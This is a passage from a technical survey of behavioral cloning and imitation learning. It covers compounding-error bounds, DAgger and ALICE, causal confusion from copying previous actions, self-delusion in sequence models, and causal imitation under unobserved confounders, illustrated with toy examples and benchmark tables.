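which is close to T²ε/2 as long as Tε is small. The copying clone in the hazard example follows this formula exactly, with ε = 0.05. Over the ten steps after a correct start, it makes 0.5 mistakes on average when it sees the expert's previous action, and 2.07 when it sees its own.

### Errors in the learner's own states

The cost grows more slowly if the clone has a low error rate in the states it reaches by itself. Let ε now stand for that error rate. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

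J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In the proof, the clone acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes only who acts at that step, in a state that the clone's own actions produced. This adds cost only if the clone disagrees with the expert there, and it adds at most u, because the expert takes over again at the next step. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the clone alone takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε.

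The value of u depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. It is 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert, and it stays small if the expert can get the car back on course within a few steps. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn may be irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

The two bounds measure ε in different states. This matters because the copying clone's error rate is 5% in the expert's states and 50% in its own. Spencer and colleagues obscure this distinction when they restate the quadratic bound with the error measured in the learner's states.

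### How DAgger works

To get a low error rate in its own states, the learner needs labels there. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, collects them as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add these labeled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
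5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In a variant, the expert takes some of the actions during early runs, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with states a better policy would never reach.

Each new policy reaches different states, so a low error on the old data does not guarantee a low error in the next run. The proof for DAgger handles this with a result from online learning. A learner has *no regret* if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate, measured on the states it reaches, within order 1/T of the lowest average error that any single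 policy could have achieved over all the rounds. Deep networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the proof does not cover them. DAgger's performance is also limited by the set of policies the learner can choose from.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller steered the kart using a small image as input. Training the controller by ordinary cloning on more of the human expert's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, each about one lap long, and never fell off after fifteen.

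In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, and the ordinary clone often got stuck against one. DAgger's clones also got stuck there in early rounds, but they received labels for those positions and learned to get out. The best version traveled an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues attribute the ordinary clone's failure to the lack of expert examples from those positions. But the clone's inputs included its last six actions, so a habit of repeating them could also have kept Mario stuck. They did not test a clone without those inputs.

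A third test involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A classifier given only the image of each letter got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, even though that letter was always correct in training but was the classifier's own prediction in testing. DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%. An input that depends on the learner's own output can therefore help even without DAgger, if the other evidence is strong enough to stop errors from spreading.

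### DAgger and the hazard example

Suppose the first policy in DAgger is the copying clone from the hazard example. Half of its runs latch on braking and the other half on not braking. The expert then labels every step of these runs. In the new data, the previous action matches the correct one only 50% of the time, compared with 95% in the expert's recordings. In an equal mixture of the two datasets, the previous action is right 72.5% of the time. The sensor is right 90% of the time in both datasets, so the best predictor now follows the sensor and the latching stops. Error on the expert's recordings rises from 5% to 10%, while deployed error falls from 50% to 10%.

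Copying the previous action stops being the best rule once the clone's runs exceed one ninth of the data, because the previous action is then right less than 90% of the time. Copying does not become the best rule again in later rounds, because when the clone follows the sensor, its previous action is right 86% of the time, which is still less accurate than the sensor.

However, the learner's runs have to vary. If they all got stuck braking, every example where the previous action was not braking would come from the expert, and in those examples repeating the previous action would still be right 19 times out of 20. The next policy would follow the sensor while braking, but once it released the brake, it would never brake again. It would take another round of DAgger to record and correct that failure.

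### Is there a confounder at all?

Spencer and colleagues' main objection to de Haan and colleagues is that their experiments contain no true confounder. A set of inputs X and an action A are unconfounded if

P(A | do(X)) = P(A | X)

This condition requires the recordings to show the same relation between inputs and action as an experiment that sets the inputs from outside. The brake light alone fails it, but the clone's inputs also include the road. When the road is clear, the driver does not brake, whether the light is on because of earlier braking or because a mechanic switched it on. If the inputs include everything that causes the action, observing them all gives the same action probabilities as setting them all. Behavioral cloning then already estimates the quantity that de Haan and colleagues want the clone to match.

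Cloning should therefore eventually find the expert's policy, given unlimited data, a network that can represent that policy, and *full support*, meaning every combination of inputs appears in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues attribute cloning's failures to limited data or *misspecification*, where the learner's class of policies does not include the expert's. Either one leaves some error, spread unevenly over the recordings. A copying clone errs when braking starts or stops.

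The objection is correct for the causal graph that de Haan and colleagues drew, but it depends heavily on full support. Suppose the expert in MountainCar always pushes in the direction the car is moving. Then no number of recordings will show the car moving fast to the right just after a push to the left. A clone that makes a mistake may reach that state. A rule based on velocity and a rule based on the previous action can both fit almost all of the recordings and still disagree about what to do there. In this case, the failure to cover the state and the failure to show which input matters are the same gap in the data.

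Spencer and colleagues' view is consistent with the success of de Haan and colleagues' mask search, because hiding the previous action removes the input that shifts most. But the search used the same demonstrations, so in the control tasks and games where it worked, the choice of input must have caused much of the poor performance.

Spencer and colleagues also concede that if the expert's action depends on something the learner cannot observe, de Haan and colleagues are right and the clone can do badly even with unlimited data. The hazard example is such a case. The recordings contain all four combinations of a right or wrong sensor and a right or wrong previous action, but copying is still the best predictor however many recordings there are. Real drivers also know things that a camera misses, so the concession may cover much of driving.

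They also object on practical grounds that de Haan and colleagues' remedy needs an expert to intervene, as DAgger does, though perhaps with far fewer queries. This is true of the version that searches by querying an expert, but the other version needs only the total reward for each episode.

### Three regimes of difficulty

In Spencer and colleagues' analysis, whether errors compound depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. They measure the second condition with a *density ratio*, which is how often the learner visits a state divided by how often the expert does. C is the largest value of this ratio over all states. If C is 10, the learner visits no state more than ten times as often as the expert does.

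| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Extra cost of plain cloning | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | More data and a flexible enough network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No, so C is infinite | Up to T²ε | Expert queries, as in DAgger |

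The bound in the middle row follows from Ross and colleagues' second theorem. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate in its own states is at most C times its error rate in the expert's states. Replacing ε with Cε in uTε gives TCuε.

The hazard example falls in the Goldilocks regime. The learner cannot see the hazard, so it cannot represent the expert's policy. The previous action is wrong on 5% of the expert's steps and 50% of the latched clone's steps, so C is 10. Multiplying the 5% error rate by 10 gives 50%, the error rate that latching eventually produces.

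### Correcting the shift with a simulator

Asking an expert to label the learner's states is often impractical. A human driver would have to say, moment by moment, how far to turn the wheel while the learner steers the car. For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of algorithms called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which uses the original recordings and a simulator without querying the expert again.

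The simplest version weights each recorded step by its density ratio, so that states the learner visits more often than the expert count for more. These weights depend on the policy being trained, so ALICE repeatedly runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the weights and retrains, in a loop similar to DAgger's. If γ is the error in the estimated ratios and ε is the weighted training error, the performance gap between the learner and the expert is at most Tu(ε + γ).

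In the hazard example, this would give ten times the normal weight to steps where the expert's previous action differs from the correct current one, and about half the normal weight to the others. The previous action would then be right on only half of the weighted data, so the sensor would be the better predictor. But the weights have to reflect the hazard itself. If they depended only on the sensor and the previous action, all steps with the same values for both would get the same weight, and copying the previous action would remain the best prediction for each pair of values. The expert's recorded actions reveal the hazard in this toy case, but recordings of real driving may not contain what the expert knew, and a simulator does not supply the missing information.

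Another version compares the states that actions lead to instead of the actions themselves. It trains the policy to make its next states resemble the expert's, using an adversary to search for any statistic that distinguishes them. Spencer and colleagues take this loss from an earlier algorithm called FAIL. It works without a finite C, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's state distribution in one step. If recovery takes k steps, the method's performance gap with the expert can grow to order T²ε again, while DAgger's stays at order kTε. The last version combines the adversary with the density-ratio weights, so its bound no longer depends on u if the ratios are exact.

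GAIL needs the same resources as ALICE and also matches distributions. It trains one network to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and rewards the policy when that network classifies the policy's pairs as the expert's. In the hazard example, the expert's action agrees with the sensor on 90% of steps and the latched clone's on only 50%, so the network could easily distinguish a latched clone from the expert. This may be why including the previous action in the input did not clearly hurt GAIL on Hopper.

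### Plain cloning on standard benchmarks

Spencer and colleagues then trained ordinary clones on common control tasks, using 25 expert demonstrations for each. They also trained clones that received the previous action as an extra input. The table shows average rewards and their variation.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 ± 0.0 | 500.0 ± 0.0 | 500.0 ± 0.0 |
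| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |

Most policies trained by ordinary behavioral cloning performed close to the expert. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and cannot show the compounding errors that engineers meet on real roads. They say that better optimization and different networks gave reasonable results where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning performed poorly.

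The MountainCar row challenges the first view most directly, because de Haan and colleagues had found that seeing the previous action hurt clones on that task. Here it made no clear difference. The challenge is weaker for the simulated walking robots. In Walker2d, the clone's average fell from 97% to 81% of the expert's reward when it could see the previous action, and the average in Ant also dropped, although both results vary widely between runs. The table also has no previous-action test for Hopper or the Atari games, which made up the rest of de Haan and colleagues' evidence.

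Plain cloning did so well that Spencer and colleagues had no room to show an improvement. They report no scores for ALICE, their proposed remedy, so the case for it rests on their theorems. They ask for new benchmarks in which the learner cannot fully represent the expert but the demonstrations still cover the states it will reach. They also suggest that researchers use carefully tuned cloning as the lower baseline and DAgger as the upper one, rather than random behavior and the expert.

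### What later theory changed

Later work has shown that long tasks are not always a problem for cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a theorem that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. It concerns clones trained with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. If the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the expert's is at most

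2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and the Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. The length of the task does not appear, so if each run gets a total score between 0 and 1, the clone's shortfall need not grow with length unless longer tasks require a larger policy class.

The case where the expert and the clone are both deterministic shows why. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of runs has only a 0.9ⁿ chance of agreeing with all n demonstrations, whether each lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The older quadratic bound is still correct, but it starts from a given error rate and does not account for how the learner achieved it. This is encouraging for Spencer and colleagues' easy regime, which they had considered only with unlimited data.

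Rohatgi and colleagues show that the dependence on length returns under misspecification, when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. In some problems, the best available policy has a squared distance of ε² from the expert, but log-loss training picks one whose squared distance is of order Tε², up to a constant limit. Here ε measures distance, not an error rate. The ρ-estimator avoids this growth but is too slow to be practical. Any method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each step has an approximation factor that grows in proportion to T in the worst case, and Rohatgi and colleagues include online imitation learning objectives in this limit. One of their examples of misspecification is an expert whose actions depend on the whole history when the learner sees only the present.

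Continuous actions cause problems even when the learner can represent the expert. A clone can match "brake" or "don't brake" exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle to the last decimal. If each action is scored as right or wrong, the clone is wrong at every step, so ε is 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the clone's actions are from the expert's. It constructs problems in which the deployment error is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

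This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well enough on the demonstrations destabilizes one of the systems, where its small errors then grow.

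This result strongly supports the second view, since feedback makes the clone fail even though it observes the full state and has no nuisance correlate to copy. It also complicates the easy regime, because a learner that can represent the expert perfectly may still do very badly on a long task with any realistic amount of data, although unlimited data would remove the error. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data and returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state.

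Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways to avoid exponential growth in error. If the expert's data are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the system stable, plain cloning works and errors compound only to a limited extent. A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep it stable, though the search may be slow. More complex policies also avoid exponential growth in this particular construction. In a simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. All the learned policies eventually did worse than applying no control, because the system was stable by itself. If the system is unstable without control, no policy class avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and the learner needs more than the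 expert's recordings.

Interacting with the environment can supply what the demonstrations lack, but the learner has to practice in the right states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) examines methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations and then improve the policy by searching locally around them. Under a condition on the policy class, these methods avoid compounding errors. When the learner cannot match the expert everywhere, practicing only in the expert's states may be a poor choice. For example, the expert may walk a tightrope that the learner cannot. The paper proves that it helps to also practice in states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach.

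## Third view: the learner mistakes its own actions for the expert's

A learner may be unable to match the expert because the expert knows something the learner cannot observe. Spencer and colleagues concede that a clone can then fail even with unlimited data. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) focus on this case and explain how the failure happens.

An expert's action is evidence of what the expert knew. If a driver brakes for no visible reason, there is probably something in the road. The learner's own braking isn't evidence of an obstacle, because the learner had no information about one when it braked. But the learner was trained only on recordings of the expert, so it treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

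### The prize and the frog

One small example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts these recordings as well as possible. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once the expert has chosen, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box. When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it assigns a 100% probability to the prize being in the box it picked, when the true probability is 50%.

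Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that the player opens and o what the player finds there. If the model *conditions* on a, treating it as something it observed, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If it treats a as an intervention, the rule becomes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The two posteriors differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. This factor is 1 for one arrangement and 0 for the other, so it settles the question before the box is open. Under do(a) it drops out, because the model's choice did not depend on θ, and the probability of a prize stays at one half.

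The mistake also prevents the model from learning from the result. Suppose it opens box 1 and finds the frog. The first formula assigns both arrangements a probability of zero, since the expert would never have opened that box. The second correctly assigns a probability of one to the prize being in box 2.

The recordings cannot show which formula is right. If a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the recordings would look the same, but the choice would determine where the prize was. The model therefore needs the additional information that the prize was in place before the choice.

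If the model's inputs include the prize's location, both formulas give the same answer. This is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' objection that nothing is confounded when the inputs include every cause of the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues also expect little harm when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### How a failure can strengthen a wrong belief

When the learner chooses repeatedly, it gets feedback that might correct its mistake. Ortega and colleagues test this with a five-armed *bandit*, a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

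Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result is three times as likely from an ordinary arm as from the best one, so it is 3:1 evidence against arm 3 being the best. But the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when it is not, so a learner that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also counts the pull as 6:1 evidence in favor. The net effect is 2:1 in favor, so each failed pull doubles the learner's odds that arm 3 is the best.

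Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each kind, and arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. Among the learners that conditioned on their past actions, one pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid only five times. Another settled on arm 2, and the third found the best arm. All three learners that treated their past actions as interventions were mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. They used *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a guess about the best arm from the current probabilities and acting as the expert would if the guess were right.

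The correct calculation still uses the learner's actions, because a payout is uninformative unless the learner knows which arm produced it. Masking past actions, as in de Haan and colleagues' remedy, would remove the false evidence, but in the bandit it would also make the feedback useless.

### Latching in longer tasks

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that this error explains latching. Two of them, Choudhury and Bagnell, had also worked on *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, and they treat missing information as one source of misspecification, so their account extends the second view as much as it competes with it.

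They assume a hidden *context* c, such as the identity of the best arm, which stays the same for a whole episode. The learner has a history h of states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, and uses it to infer c. A learner trained *off-policy*, on recordings of someone else, computes

p_off(c | h) ∝ p(c) · ∏ π*(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

where π* is the expert's policy and ∏ multiplies the terms for all steps so far. A learner trained *on-policy*, in situations it brings about itself, computes

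p_on(c | h) ∝ p(c) · ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

The extra factor π*(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) plays the same role as P(a | θ) in the box example, but it enters at every step. If the first action was a random guess, the off-policy learner treats it as the expert's, becomes more likely to repeat it, and then counts the repetition as further evidence.

Swamy and colleagues tested both formulas on five-armed bandits for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials for each combination of expert error and feedback error. The learners applied Bayes' rule to the bandit's probabilities instead of training a network, so neither a shortage of data nor poor optimization can explain the results. In some settings, the off-policy learner picked its first arm at random and kept repeating it, so it succeeded in only one episode out of five, which is chance level. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting except where the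 feedback carried no information because it was right exactly half the time.

The off-policy learner did not always fail, but a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. The formulas suggest why the transitions are so sharp. Each pull adds false evidence for an arm, while the feedback adds true evidence for or against it. Over 2,000 steps, even a slight average advantage for either kind of evidence grows into near certainty. In Ortega and colleagues' bandit, for example, a pull adds false evidence of 6:1 for the arm, which outweighs the true evidence of 3:1 against it from a failure. If the best arm succeeded 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would count 19:1 against the arm, and the same learner would eventually switch to another.

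The off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert was less reliable. Such an expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best arm, so the learner does less damage by mistaking its own choices for the expert's. Swamy and colleagues connect this to the density ratio, which is lower with a noisy expert because the expert's runs look more like the learner's.

### Remembering the sensor in the hazard example

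In the hazard example, the learner's actions affect neither the hazard nor the sensor, so the learner can ignore its actions and rely on its memory of the sensor readings. Suppose it starts from even odds and the sensor reports a hazard. The odds of a hazard are now 9:1. By the next step the hazard may have switched, which lowers the odds to about 6:1. A second report of a hazard raises them to about 55:1, and the chance of another switch lowers them to about 14:1. If the third reading reports no hazard, the odds fall to about 14:9, which still favors a hazard, so the learner keeps braking. If the sensor had reported a hazard only once before that reading, the odds would have fallen to about 6:9, which favors no hazard.

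This learner can keep its decision for one step after a contrary reading, but it never gets stuck on it. Because the hazard switches with probability 0.05, past readings can never support odds above 19:1. One contrary reading reduces these odds to about 2:1 at most, and a second reverses the decision.

If the learner remembers only the last three readings, the best rule is to follow the majority. The table compares this rule with the two simpler clones.

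| Rule | Error on expert recordings | Long-run error on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest reading | 10% | 10% |
| Copy the previous action | 5% | 50% |
| Follow the majority of the last three readings | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The majority rule performs better on the road than either of the others, but copying would still have the lower held-out error. Adding memory to an ordinary clone does not solve this problem, because remembered readings do not help predict the expert's next action once the previous one is known. A clone that receives both will still copy the previous action.

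Leaving out the previous action works here because the learner can't infer it from the rest of its input. On a real road, earlier camera images can reveal the previous action, as they would have for the off-road truck.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that makes a network treat its own actions as interventions, without anyone having to write down the posterior. Each training episode works as follows:

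1. Draw a task at random and show its hidden details to the expert but not to the learner.
2. Have the learner predict the expert's next action, and draw the learner's own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what it would do at this point, and penalize the learner by −log of the probability it gave to that answer.
4. Discard the expert's answer, carry out the learner's action and let the environment respond.
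5. Score the learner's prediction of the response against what actually happened, and return to step 2.

They call step 3 *counterfactual teaching* because the expert's answer describes an action that nobody carries out. Step 5 is *factual teaching*, which is useful but not essential if the learner only needs a policy.

They prove that a sufficiently flexible learner trained this way converges to P(aₜ | do(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), o₁, …, oₜ₋₁), where aₜ is the expert's next action, the earlier actions are the learner's own and the o's are the observations. The learner chose its past actions without seeing the hidden details, so those actions carry no extra information about the task. Among training episodes with the same history, the expert's answers therefore have exactly the frequencies the learner should reproduce. In the box example, if the learner opens box 1 a thousand times in training, the prize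 will be there about five hundred times.

The expert has to be present for this. If a recording begins with the expert choosing box 1 but the learner chooses box 2, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with box 2, but the prize was in a different place in that one. Even a dataset of every possible sequence of actions and observations wouldn't help, because each recording still reflects what its expert knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training from recordings alone requires assumptions about what was hidden, and they leave open how to build these in.

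In practice, counterfactual teaching closely resembles DAgger, since in both the expert says what to do in situations that the learner reached. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, with a logarithmic penalty. The second and third views therefore lead to nearly the same remedy, but they differ on when it is needed. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage shrinks if the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly, whereas with hidden information the bias remains no matter how much data the learner has or how flexible it is.

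### When on-policy learning can catch up

Even an on-policy learner has to guess at first, so Swamy and colleagues ask whether its average performance over a long episode approaches the expert's. They prove that it does under three main conditions:

- The history eventually reveals enough about the context to judge which actions are good.
- The learner's class of policies includes one that can use this information to match the expert in the long run.
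- The expert could recover from any early mistake at a bounded total cost, H.

If the learner's error in its own states approaches ε, its average shortfall is at most Hε. Early errors drop out of this bound because their effect on the average fades. The bound for off-policy learning is weaker because it sums all the errors over the episode, including the early ones.

They illustrate the difference with a learner walking along a cliff, who falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance of falling at each step approaches zero as t grows, but the chance of surviving T steps is only 1/(T + 1), so the learner almost certainly falls eventually and earns nothing afterwards. The example has no hidden context, so it supports the point about lasting mistakes rather than the one about self-delusion. On-policy training would not guarantee success either, because nobody can recover from the fall.

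The hazard example meets the recovery condition but not the first condition, because the hazard keeps changing and no amount of history identifies it permanently. The learner can avoid latching but will never match an expert who sees the hazard.

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert knew the target, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The four-legged Ant had a similar task, but its learner saw the target speed after 200 steps.

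An ordinary clone earned less reward on average when it received the last five states and the last four actions than when it received only the current state. DAgger's reward did not drop sharply when it received the same history. Late in an episode, DAgger also predicted the expert's actions in the states it reached itself more accurately with the history than without it. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because DAgger also received expert labels for new states, which could have helped for the reasons described under the second view. Swamy and colleagues did not include a clone that saw past states without past actions, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the clone's reward came from the past actions.

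### When no policy can match the expert

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when recordings are enough to match the expert exactly. In their main example, drone recordings of a highway show the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simple numerical version, the right action depends on a coin flip that only the driver can work out, with the help of the light. The driver always succeeds, while a clone that takes each action as often as the driver does succeeds half the time, and no other policy using the same information can do better.

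Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy that gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert's in every possible world with the same causal graph. They prove that this requires a set Z of the learner's inputs that satisfies a *backdoor* condition, which means that, given Z, the expert's action and the reward are connected only through the action's effects. If such a set exists, the learner can imitate the expert by choosing each action as often as the expert did for the same value of Z.

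A missing input does not always matter. If the tail light influenced the driver but not success, copying how often the driver took each action would be enough. An extra input can also do harm. In another version, the learner could see whether the car to the left was braking. That car responds to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. If the car brakes while the light is off, bad weather becomes the more likely explanation. Using its braking as an input therefore links the light, and through it the expert's action, to the weather. In a simulation, the reward distribution of a clone that used this input differed from the expert's by 0.294, measured as the sum of the differences in probability. Without the input, the difference was 0.002.

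The condition uses only the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show that when a case fails it, the learner can sometimes still imitate the expert by using the recorded probabilities. This works if the recordings include an intermediate result through which the action affects the reward and show how the action changes that result. The learner can then choose its actions so that the result occurs as often as it did for the expert.

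When a task requires a sequence of actions, the learner's own earlier actions become a problem again. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example with two coins hidden from the learner. The expert sees the first coin and copies it in its first action. A signal then shows whether the two coins landed differently, and the expert copies that signal in its second action. Under the task's rules, this strategy always succeeds. The learner sees the signal but has to guess the first action, and its chance of success is 50% whatever it does next.

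In the recordings, the expert's first action and the signal together reveal the second coin, but the learner's first action carries no information about it. The usual backdoor condition for a series of actions doesn't account for this difference, so Kumor and colleagues replace it with one that is applied to each action assuming the learner will take all the later ones. They prove that the new condition is necessary and sufficient.

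A later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the condition and includes a case where the first action cannot match the expert's, but the second is chosen without regard to the first and prevents it from affecting the reward.

These impossibility results are compatible with Swamy and colleagues' success in the bandit. The bandit is not imitable by Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, because the expert knows the best arm on the first pull and the learner has to guess. But the best arm stays the same and each pull provides new evidence about it, so the learner can still match the expert's long-run average. The learner can't catch up this way in Kumor and colleagues' example, because the first coin matters immediately and the learner has only one chance to match it.

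Some newer methods try to infer the missing information from recordings without a complete causal graph. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) considers the case where the expert can observe some hidden variables and others act as noise that misleads the learner. Its method trains a policy on the history to recover what the expert knew. To keep out the noise, it requires the policy's average error to be zero for each value of variables the noise does not affect. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, such methods replace knowledge of the graph with stronger assumptions about the noise, such as a limit on how long it lasts.

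### Mazes with a misleading compass

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* applies Kumor and colleagues' condition to tasks with a thousand or more steps. In one set of mazes, a simulated ant must navigate in a wind that nobody can observe directly. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the learner instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. In a second set, a humanoid robot walks through earth tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor instead of the expert's knowledge of the robot's speed.

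Under the condition, the learner should ignore the compass and the vibration sensor. The experiment compares four imitation methods with and without these inputs. Besides cloning and GAIL, it includes SQIL, which rewards the learner for the expert's recorded steps but not for its own, and IQ-Learn, which infers a reward from the expert's behavior. The wind and tremors followed a different pattern in the final test than in the recordings. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

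| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Cloning, sensor ignored | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| GAIL, sensor ignored | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL, sensor ignored | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn, sensor ignored | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Cloning, sensor used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
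| GAIL, sensor used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL, sensor used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn, sensor used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the ant mazes, cloning often succeeded when it ignored the compass and never succeeded when it didn't. Even with the right inputs, it did worse in longer mazes. In the large ant maze, it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted away and could not recover, as the second view predicts.

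This is strong evidence that hidden influences can make a clone fail, but weaker evidence for self-delusion. GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn all ran their own policies during training, and while the wind still followed its original pattern, the versions with the compass earned about as much reward as those without it. The fault appeared only when the wind changed, so the learners' own actions had not exposed it.

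A one-step example in the same work rules out reweighting the recordings as a remedy. A traveler chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed route, which succeeds only when there is no wind. The wind blows 25% of the time in the recordings, so both routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever it is facing. The compass helps predict this choice. A clone that follows the compass succeeds 69% of the time in the original conditions, but only 40% once the wind blows 75% of the time. A clone that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route, the expert's more common choice, succeeds 75% of the time in both conditions.

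For every combination of inputs, following the compass is the best prediction of the expert's action, so giving some combinations more weight cannot change the best prediction. Similarly, density-ratio weights based only on the sensor and the previous action could not stop the copying in the hazard example.

Ignoring the compass does not always help. When the disturbance was at 15% of its original strength, GAIL succeeded in 80.5% of runs in the medium ant maze with the compass and 76.6% without it. SQIL and IQ-Learn also reached about 80% with the compass, but their success rates fell to zero when the disturbance was at half its original strength.

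The method needs the causal graph in advance, so it did not itself identify the compass as misleading. If the graph leaves out a hidden influence on the expert's action, the method may keep an input that it should ignore. It also assumes that each hidden disturbance affects only a few later steps. This assumption cuts the time needed to choose the inputs from about four hours to a few seconds, but it excludes long-lasting hidden causes such as another driver's intentions.

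## Fourth view: copying is a shortcut that offline training can discourage

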